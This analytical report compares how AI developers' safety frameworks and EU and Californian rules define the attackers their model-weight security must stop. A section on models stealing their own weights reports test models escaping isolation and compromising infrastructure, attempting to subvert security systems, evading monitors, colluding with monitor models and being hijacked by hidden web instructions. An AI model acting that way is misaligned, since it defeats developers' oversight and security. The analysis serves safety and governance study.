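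The two passages most likely differ because the first is about theft and the second is about misuse. Level 2+ appears under security mitigations, which protect the weights. The second passage, on baseline controls, comes at the end of the section on deployment mitigations, which limit what people can do with a running model. For the misuse thresholds, Google requires deployment mitigations only when it releases a model outside the company, so the second passage seems to explain why Google doesn't require the same safeguards when its own staff use the model.

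An engineer who wanted to help a friend make a weapon could misuse an internal version of the model by asking it for instructions, or steal the model by copying its weights to the friend's server. Google could respond to the misuse by closing the engineer's account, leaving the friend with only the answers the engineer had already passed on. With the stolen weights, the friend could question the model indefinitely and share it with others, so it seems reasonable for Google to ask for more protection against theft.

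This reading doesn't explain what Google means by "insider misuse", which Google doesn't define, or why it lists background checks both as a baseline control and as an extra measure at level 2+. Perhaps level 2+ calls for deeper checks, or for checks on more people.

A more serious problem is that misuse can be the first step in a theft. An engineer with internal access to a model that is good at hacking could use it to find a flaw in Google's systems and exploit it to reach the weights. Google's measures against theft might still stop the engineer from reaching the weights, but its case for relying on baseline controls would be weaker for a model that is good at hacking than for one that helps with biology.

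Google is more cautious about internal use at its AI research thresholds, where its deployment mitigations also apply to "high-risk internal deployments", such as using a model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research. Part of the concern is that the model itself might act against the company.

### Models that might steal their own weights

Like an employee, a model deployed inside a company may have permission to use internal systems, read confidential files and write code that other people run. If it copied its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control, which is known as self-exfiltration, the theft would involve no human attacker.

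OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in 2026, OpenAI models under test got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

Google DeepMind covers self-exfiltration in one sentence, stating that its security mitigations "also protect against" this risk. It doesn't specify which mitigations do so or how capable a model they could contain. In a footnote, Google acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale for "this case". Google seems to mean models that advance AI research in general, but the point applies at least as well to self-exfiltration, because RAND's classes describe teams of people.

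Google sets no security level for its tracked threshold on stealth and situational awareness, where it expects the risk of misaligned behaviour to begin. At this threshold, it promises periodic risk assessments and, if necessary, extra safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. A model could therefore be able to get around basic oversight before it reached any threshold that calls for RAND-style protection.

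Meta lists self-exfiltration among its emerging concerns, along with models that acquire money or computing power for themselves. It considers the methods for testing these abilities "too nascent" to include in the main part of its framework, so finding that a model could copy itself out would not alone put it in a higher risk category.

Meta tests for some of the skills involved. It checks whether a model can carry out a hidden side task while doing its assigned work, and then whether it can evade or disable the systems that monitor it. A model that did well could be rated High or Critical for loss of control, which would trigger stricter access controls on its weights. But those controls may not suit the threat, because limiting which employees can open the weights helps less against a model that exploits a flaw in the server it runs on than against one that takes over an employee's account.

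OpenAI is the most explicit of the three. It wrote in 2025 that its approach to Critical models would need to be robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external", and to misaligned models. It also warned that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

At the High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment only for models with strong cyber abilities, as AI Lab Watch pointed out. The requirement doesn't cover a model that reaches High only in AI self-improvement, although such a model would probably work inside OpenAI's research systems every day. In practice the gap may be small, because a model that can do the work of a good research engineer is likely to be good at hacking too. OpenAI also says it may require a report on misalignment safeguards for any High model that can work for long periods without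 human direction.

OpenAI's May 2026 framework lists model sandboxing under "insider threats", next to staff screening and training, but doesn't explain why. The placement suggests that OpenAI sees the model as a kind of insider, though sandboxes can also confine code that a dishonest employee runs. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 explicitly treats the model as a kind of insider.

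Neither Microsoft nor Amazon sets a threshold for this risk in its framework.

### Why budgets and headcounts fit a model badly

RAND's figures for team size, time and budget work reasonably well for a criminal gang, because a gang that wants to do more usually has to hire more people or spend more money, but they are much less informative about a model.

A developer may run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and it's unclear whether these would count as one attacker or thousands. The copies would use computing power that the developer already pays for, so an attack might cost the model nothing. They could also work around the clock and much faster than people, which makes "several months" of effort hard to interpret.

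RAND assumes that an insider has valuable access but limited skill, whereas a model such as OpenAI's Astra could have an insider's access and also be an exceptional hacker. The closest human equivalent might be an expert hacker whom a state has placed on the staff as part of an OC4 or OC5 operation.

In other respects a model is weaker than an amateur. It can't walk out of a building with a hard drive. After escaping, it would also need somewhere to run. A leading model needs expensive hardware, which it would have to pay for without attracting attention. Putting the model in a single attacker class would obscure this mix of strengths and weaknesses.

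Defences against human insiders also work differently against a model. Background checks are useless, and a model can't lose a career or go to prison. Requiring a second person's approval still helps, but if a copy of the same model gives the second approval, it may add little protection. OpenAI lists collusion between a model and the models that monitor it among the behaviours it is researching.

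Limits on outgoing data work well whoever the thief is. If a model's weights took up four terabytes, a thief could copy them out over an unrestricted connection of ten gigabits per second in about an hour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. If both steps took the full time, the theft could be complete before the pause. With a physical limit of one gigabyte a day, the same theft would take almost 11 years, so staff would have plenty of time to notice it.

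A model is in one way easier to prepare for than a human spy, because the developer can test the actual attacker. OpenAI gave models very difficult tasks to see whether they would try to compromise the security systems around them instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. These results are evidence about the models' inclinations, which RAND's scale doesn't measure because it assumes the attacker wants to steal the weights.

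OpenAI has also suggested tests that don't depend on the model's inclinations. Testers could train a model to be as hostile as possible and see whether the monitors catch it. They could also test a model against weaker versions of the company's security controls. If it can't get past those, it is unlikely to get past the real ones.

Such tests can mislead. One of Meta's loss-of-control scenarios is a model whose behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use. Developers can also misjudge a model's skill. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman acknowledges that the company underestimated its models' real-world cyber abilities.

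A model may also attack on someone else's behalf. OpenAI's safeguards against misaligned models cover "subversion by an adversary", in which the model becomes something like a bribed employee. For example, a criminal with a budget of a few hundred dollars could hide instructions in a web page that a company's coding agent is likely to read. If the agent followed them, the criminal would gain the access of a trusted insider. RAND's scale would put the criminal in OC1 by budget, although the attack might be as dangerous as one in OC3.

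A developer could describe this kind of attacker more usefully by its access and abilities than by its budget. For instance, the developer could say it assumes a model has an engineer's permissions and can find unknown software flaws, and that it aims to stop any attempt to copy the weights before 1% of them have left its systems. Red teams could test that claim with the model itself, and the developer could update the claim whenever a new model had more access or skill.

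## Conditions that allow weaker protection

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta each set a standard for securing dangerous models, but each describes circumstances in which it may fall short of that standard. Most of these exceptions depend on what other developers have done. For example, a company might protect a model less because a competitor has already published the weights of a similar one.

Google and OpenAI consider competitors' models when deciding how much protection a model needs, but not when deciding whether it counts as dangerous. Google measures its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI measures its High threshold for biology against the tools available in 2021. A model can therefore reach either threshold even if anyone can download an equivalent.

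### Google DeepMind: no weaker than similar models

Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk allow a model to have less than the recommended level of security if Google judges its security adequate. One reason Google may do so is that the security matches or exceeds that of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". Google also says it may adjust the recommended level itself if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security, since stronger security would then achieve little.

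The rule on accepting risk is the looser of the two. The other models don't have to be public, equal protection is enough, and Google doesn't promise to announce that it has relied on the comparison. The other models might also be Google's own. Google gives the example of a "non-Google" model when it describes a similar comparison for deployment safeguards, but the rule on security has no such limit.

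Suppose Google and a competitor both finish models that reach the cyber threshold in the same month, and both have SL2 security instead of the recommended 2+. Google could accept its own security because it matches the competitor's, and a competitor with the same rule could do likewise. Both would then be below what Google calls the minimum for the whole field without having broken their own rules.

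Google doesn't explain how it would find out what security a competitor applies. Finding out is easy when the competitor has published its weights, but developers of closed models disclose so little that Google would have to rely on general descriptions or private information.

The same exception applies at the AI research thresholds, including the one for which Google recommends level 4. This is a little surprising, because Google lists competitors' models as a factor in choosing deployment safeguards at the misuse thresholds but not at the AI research ones. At the tracked thresholds, which have no recommended level, Google's most concrete test of adequate security is the comparison with similar models.

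Google may also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Some such exception is unavoidable, because a company can't both publish weights and protect them from theft. But Google uses the same wording for a model that could replace its own researchers, and it doesn't say whose benefits count. Google seems very unlikely to publish such a model, so it could easily have excluded such models from the exception.

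Finally, Google writes that its recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them. This could be an appeal for common standards or an advance justification for doing less. The claim is too strong for a company that leads the field. If only Google has a model with a certain ability, securing that model keeps the ability from thieves, even if Google's less advanced competitors are careless.

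### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI has a more restrictive exception, which it calls "marginal risk". It applies when another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards in that area of capability, but only if:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
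- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The OpenAI clause behind this report does cover Critical models, but only in that case.

OpenAI's clause is harder to abuse than Google's because it requires a developer to remain more protective than the competitor it cites. If all the leading developers had the same standard and followed OpenAI's rule, the one with the weakest safeguards would have no weaker competitor to cite, so it would have to meet the full standard. The others could then no longer cite it to justify falling short. Under Google's wording, they could all settle at the same low level.

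This protection disappears when a developer outside the arrangement publishes its weights. Those weights have no security against theft, so any security at OpenAI would be "more protective". Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would then prevent it from weakening its security.

The clause refers only to "safeguards", and it is unclear whether that includes security. In the next section of the framework, OpenAI defines safeguards to include security controls, but its table of thresholds lists the two separately. OpenAI probably meant mainly deployment safeguards, since it would adjust them one area at a time. For example, it could relax its filters on biology questions and keep those on hacking. It couldn't relax security this way, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model's abilities in both areas. If the clause does cover security, the weights should still get the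 protection that their most dangerous ability requires.

OpenAI also considers competitors when its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient. One of the group's four factors is the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The three conditions do not apply to this factor, so a competitor's release could influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

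OpenAI does not appear to have used the marginal-risk clause for Astra, its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, describes additional protections and doesn't mention the clause. This omission is fairly good evidence, because OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge using the clause. The clause may soon change, since OpenAI plans to revise the framework. OpenAI's separate framework for legal compliance does not mention competitors' models in its rules for accepting risk.

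### Feasibility and cost at Meta

At its Critical threshold, Meta promises to prevent tampering and theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". At High, the threshold below, it makes the same promise without this qualifier. Taken literally, this means Meta promises less protection for its more dangerous models.

Limiting the promise to what is "technically feasible" makes sense, because a Critical model might attract attackers whom no company can reliably stop, and Meta may not want to promise the impossible. That doesn't explain "commercially practicable", which is about cost. For instance, Meta could put the weights on a network with no outside connection, but it couldn't easily run a chatbot from there. The second qualifier would let Meta reject that measure as bad for business, and Meta doesn't say how large a cost would justify doing so. This qualifier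 matters less if Meta keeps its separate promise to continue developing a Critical model only once safeguards have reduced the risk.

Meta also compares each model with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies'. It uses the comparison to anticipate risks and choose tests and safeguards, and does not cite a competitor's weak security as a reason to weaken its own. However, one of its two definitions of Critical covers a model whose deployment would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a public model could already enable the same catastrophe, Meta might decide its own model was not unique and rate it High, which would, oddly, remove the qualifier about cost.

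Microsoft has also limited its promises at its critical level because of limits on what it can achieve, and Anthropic apparently did the same in its 2026 rewrite. Amazon names no attacker or security level, so it has less need for an exception.

### How long a recommended level would last

Exceptions based on public models matter more when those models are close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

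Google's framework permits, but doesn't require, dropping below the recommended level 2+ when a public model has similar ability. Suppose Google releases the first model to reach its cyber threshold on 1 January 2027, and a public model catches up after 93 days. If Google treats that as sufficient reason to drop below level 2+, the recommendation stops applying on 4 April.

The period would be different for a company that finished its model earlier or later. If the lag is *L* days, and a company finishes its own model *t* days after the first release of a comparable closed model, the level binds that company for *L* − *t* days:

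- A company that finishes 60 days after the first release is bound for 33 days.
- A company that finishes 100 days after it is never bound.
- A company that finishes 60 days before it, and keeps the model inside the company until then, is bound for 153 days.

The exception would mainly help companies that are behind. A company that stays in the lead would benefit much less than one would expect from these figures. If it finishes a better model every two months and public models trail its own by three months, it always has at least one model with no public equivalent. It probably keeps its newest models on the same systems as its older ones, so in practice the recommended level of protection would always apply.

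### Which ability to compare

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the lag by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight with private questions. The table applies each estimate to the same imaginary release on 1 January. The estimates cover different models and periods, so the dates are only illustrative.

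| Measure | Estimate from | Lag | Level 2+ would bind until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 93 days | 4 April 2027 |
| Combined index | Epoch AI | 4 months | 1 May 2027 |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months | Mid-May 2027 |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months | 1 May to 1 July 2027 |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months | 1 September to 1 November 2027 |

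The longest estimate is roughly three times the shortest. Private benchmarks may be a better guide than public ones, because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. A company that wanted to relax its security would have an incentive to choose a public benchmark. Google doesn't say which measure it would use.

The lag between closed and open models may also shrink. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, and after that the level would stop applying to a closed model as soon as it came out. But trends like these often don't last, so they are a weak basis for planning.

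More importantly, none of these measures tests the specific abilities that the thresholds describe. In cybersecurity, the lag could differ between tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. A developer could cite this as evidence that public models already give attackers substantial help, but a published fix shows the attacker where the flaw is. Finding an unknown flaw in a well-protected system, as Astra did, is a different and probably harder task. The lag might be close to zero for exploiting published fixes and many months for finding unknown flaws.

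General test scores are even less informative about biology. A developer can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, so an open model might equal a closed one at mathematics and programming but be much less useful to someone making a pathogen. For AI research, test scores can't show whether an open model has reached Google's acceleration threshold, because that threshold depends on whether a model has already sped up progress. An open model might have the same scores as a closed one without having done so.

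### Is it worth guarding what is already public?

The case for these exceptions is strong when a public model really is equivalent. A criminal group has no reason to spend $1 million stealing a model if it can download one that is just as useful. Strict security also slows a company's own researchers and uses money that could protect newer models. Equivalents may appear quickly. OpenAI writes in its cybersecurity action plan that frontier cyber ability is unlikely to remain concentrated in a few leading American laboratories for long. If careful companies had to protect their models without regard to public equivalents, they would spend more and more money and slow their research for little benefit to the public.

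That argument works best for models whose weights are public. It is much weaker when the competitor's model is closed but poorly secured. Perhaps nobody has stolen that model yet, and the competitor might improve its security next month. Two closed models with weak protection also give a thief two chances instead of one. If Google responded to a careless competitor by lowering its own security, it would make theft more likely, even though it could truthfully say that its protection was no worse than anyone else's.

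The argument that a public equivalent makes a stolen copy less valuable also doesn't cover tampering, which both Google and Meta promise to prevent. An altered model is no safer when an equivalent is public.

A company may need years to build the isolated networks and secure data centres that would stop an intelligence service, but an equivalent model might become public within months. A company that expects the exception to apply before it could finish building has little reason to start. When it later develops a model with no public equivalent, it won't be able to protect that model.

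## What European and American rules require developers to say about attackers

Developers wrote several of their 2026 frameworks partly to satisfy regulators. The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to specify which attackers its security is meant to stop, but the developer only has to tell the regulator. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish an account of their security, but they don't have to name any attackers.

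### The EU's Security Goal

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to protect them adequately against theft. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires each signatory to define a Security Goal that specifies the "threat actors" its measures are intended to protect against. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors".

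The glossary defines the first category using the figures RAND gives for a group of outside attackers in OC3, but changes the budget to €1 million. In the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so a signatory can't leave this attacker out.

Samwald and colleagues define insiders by their access to sensitive resources. Their examples are senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that copies itself out. They also count accidental leaks. Their definition settles some questions that most companies leave open. A researcher who works with the weights every day is clearly an insider, and an employee recruited by an intelligence service seems to be one too, since the definition doesn't depend on who is paying. The ASL-3 standard in Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded both from its scope, which would be hard to reconcile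 with the Code.

The Code doesn't name states. A signatory has to include them only if they are among the "other expected threat actors", which it must decide based partly on its models' current and expected capabilities. The developer of a leading model could hardly deny that it expects foreign intelligence services to be interested, but it could write "state-sponsored actors" without indicating how large an operation it means.

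The Code also doesn't specify how often the security measures must succeed, even as loosely as the "likely" in RAND's definition of SL3. A Security Goal only lists attackers that the measures are "intended to protect against". Two signatories could therefore name the same criminal syndicate even if one expects to stop nine in ten of its attacks and the other expects to stop half.

### How SL3 dropped out of the Code

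An earlier version, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, was stricter. Signatories would have committed to meeting "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and to achieving higher goals such as SL4 and SL5. They would have had to defend against well-resourced and motivated non-state adversaries, including human and AI insiders. The commitment covered algorithmic insights, training data and training code as well as weights.

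The final text of July 2025 drops the required RAND level and the commitment to reach a higher one. It also removes the list of other assets from the main security commitment. Instead of having to meet SL3, each signatory defines its own goal and implements a common list of measures. The text still cites RAND's report as an example of guidance that a signatory can compare itself with when it reports to the regulator.

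The drafters have not explained this change. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in the chapter as a whole, but not SL3. One plausible constraint is that the AI Act requires only adequate protection, which makes it hard to justify a single level for every model. RAND's warning that its lists of measures are not a compliance regime may also have discouraged the drafters from using its scale in a legal document, although the draft cited the goal of SL3 and not the list. Developers, who commented on every draft, may also have pushed for the change.

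Signatories must still consider much the same attackers after the change, because the glossary still describes OC3. The change had more effect on how well their security has to work. For example, Google DeepMind's level 2+ would probably have fallen short under the third draft, since it is weaker than level 3. It may satisfy the final Code, which requires Google to name insiders and non-state groups but sets no standard for how often those attackers' attempts should fail.

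METR's template for companies writing a framework also became less specific about attackers. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based on the third draft of the Code, the developer promises at least SL3, and SL4 or above for a model that automates AI research. One of its scenarios is a theft by a top state attacker. METR (2025) revised the template in August to match the final Code. In the new summary, the developer promises security "designed to protect against threat actors", so readers can't tell which attackers are meant unless the developer adds the details.

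### The security appendix

The Code's appendix sets out security objectives under five headings, with measures for achieving each objective. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 uses almost the same headings.

| Heading in the Code | Examples of measures | Heading in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| General security mitigations | Multifactor authentication, email filtering, regular software updates | No separate heading |
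| Protection of unreleased model parameters | A register of every copy, encryption, confidential computing "as appropriate" | Protection of unreleased model weights |
| Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters | Access only for the people and software that need it, limits on output | Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters |
| Insider threats | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes around models, checks of training data for tampering | Insider threats |
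| Security assurance | Outside reviews, red teams, rewards for reporting flaws, tests of staff integrity | Security assurance |

Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but they must justify the change to the regulator. They may also introduce measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. The list goes beyond what RAND asks for at SL3 in places, such as confidential computing, though the words "as appropriate" leave signatories room to decide when they need it.

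The appendix probably also explains why OpenAI lists model sandboxes under "insider threats", since the Code puts them under the same heading.

OpenAI follows the appendix much more closely than it follows the rule on attackers. A Security Goal has to specify whom the developer wants to stop. OpenAI writes that its measures serve "the goals described above", but those goals describe only what it wants to protect.

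### Models weaker than an open-weight model

The Code exempts a model from all its security requirements, including the Security Goal, if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. For any other model, the requirements apply until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

This exception is harder to use than Google's. Google may lower its recommended level when its model is not meaningfully different from public ones, but under the Code the public model has to be better. A competitor's closed model doesn't count, however poorly the competitor protects it. The developer also has to find a single open model that is better, so it couldn't point to one that is better at biology and another at hacking.

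When the exception does apply, it goes further than Google's because it removes all the requirements, including the checks for tampering. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. The natural reading is that a closed model isn't inferior to an open one if it is worse at programming but better at helping people make pathogens. A developer that looked only at a combined score might conclude that it is inferior.

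### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on attackers. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation.

Meta still has to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't follow the Code must show by other means that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information. Meta may therefore have to explain to the Commission which attackers it plans for, even though it never agreed to define a Security Goal.

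The Act's obligations for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them, for example by demanding information or ordering a recall. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission accepted that signatories might need time to put the Code's security measures in place, and said it would not necessarily treat an early shortfall as a broken commitment.

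### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

Signatories report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They have to disclose much less to the public.

| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the signatory must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text, within five business days of approval | A summary, if one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks |
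| Security Goal | A description in the report on each model | Nothing specific |
| Security measures | A description of all of them and of how they meet the goal | A high-level description, under the same condition as the summary |
| Outside security reviews | Any available reports, subject to confidentiality | Nothing specific |
| Theft of weights that counts as a serious incident | A first report within five days of learning of it | Nothing specific |

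A signatory may leave material out of its public summaries to protect commercial secrets or to avoid weakening its security. It may redact the model report it gives the AI Office only where national security law requires this.

The Code could therefore make companies more accountable without the public learning more about which attackers they plan for. If a syndicate stole a signatory's weights, the AI Office could compare the incident report with the Security Goal to see whether the company had planned to defend against such an attacker. Outsiders couldn't do this unless the company had chosen to publish its goal.

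Amazon's public framework is older than the final Code and refers only to "a malicious actor". As a signatory, Amazon must have a more specific goal for any model that the security rules cover, but it can comply by giving that goal to the AI Office without changing its public framework.

For the EU, OpenAI calls its framework a "publicly available summary", and the fuller text may contain a proper Security Goal. For California, the same document is the framework itself. It names no attackers, which shows that OpenAI thinks California requires it to say little about them.

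### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their cybersecurity practices for securing unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The requirement covers tampering as well as theft. "Internal or external parties" includes every possible attacker, and a developer can comply with this part of the law by describing its controls without saying which attackers they could stop.

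The developer also has to follow the framework it publishes, which may discourage companies from being specific about attackers. A company that promises to defeat criminal syndicates has more to explain after a theft than one that promises "protection against internal and external threats". The law didn't immediately have this effect on xAI, which kept its claim about non-state actors when it rewrote its framework for California. xAI removed the claim six months later, for reasons that are not clear.

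SB 53 has shaped other parts of the frameworks more visibly. In its May 2026 document, OpenAI defines severe harm to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. These figures match California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the death threshold is far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

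### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act came closer to describing an attacker in the version that legislators passed in June 2025, which required protections against unauthorised access and misuse, "including by sophisticated actors". That phrase is vague, but a developer that prepared only for amateurs would clearly not have complied. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. The amended act appears to use California's broader wording on the protection of weights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not in force when developers published their 2026 frameworks.

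No federal rule in force in early December 2026 appears to require AI developers to state publicly which attackers their model security is meant to stop.

### Tracing the wording of the 2026 frameworks

Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published new or revised frameworks between April and June 2026, shortly before the Commission could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules. The timing suggests that the law influenced the frameworks, but the evidence for this varies by company.

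OpenAI named California's law and the EU's Code when it released its framework. xAI was very likely responding to the Code too, because its promise to keep a "documented Security Goal" uses the Code's term. xAI also goes beyond the Code's minimum by naming state-sponsored actors.

The Code seems likely to have influenced Google's level 2+, which adds measures against "insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors". These are close to the two kinds of attacker that the Code names, and the Code also uses the unusual phrase "non-state external". Google's examples of 2+ measures include background checks and inspecting training data for tampering, both of which are on the Code's list for insiders. Google signed the Code in 2025, and its framework of that September still recommended plain level 2 for the misuse thresholds. But Google doesn't give the Code as a reason in its change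 log, and the Code and Google's framework both draw on RAND, so Google could have arrived at the same categories independently.

Meta's wording is closer to California's. Meta promises to protect its weights from "exfiltration or tampering" by "internal and external threat actors", and SB 53 covers modification or transfer by internal or external parties. Meta may have followed SB 53, since it rejected the EU's Code but has to comply with California's law. Or Meta and California's legislators may both have taken the reference to internal and external threats from the industry. Amazon wrote of "both external and internal threats" in February 2025, and OpenAI of "external and internal adversaries" that April, months before SB 53 became law.
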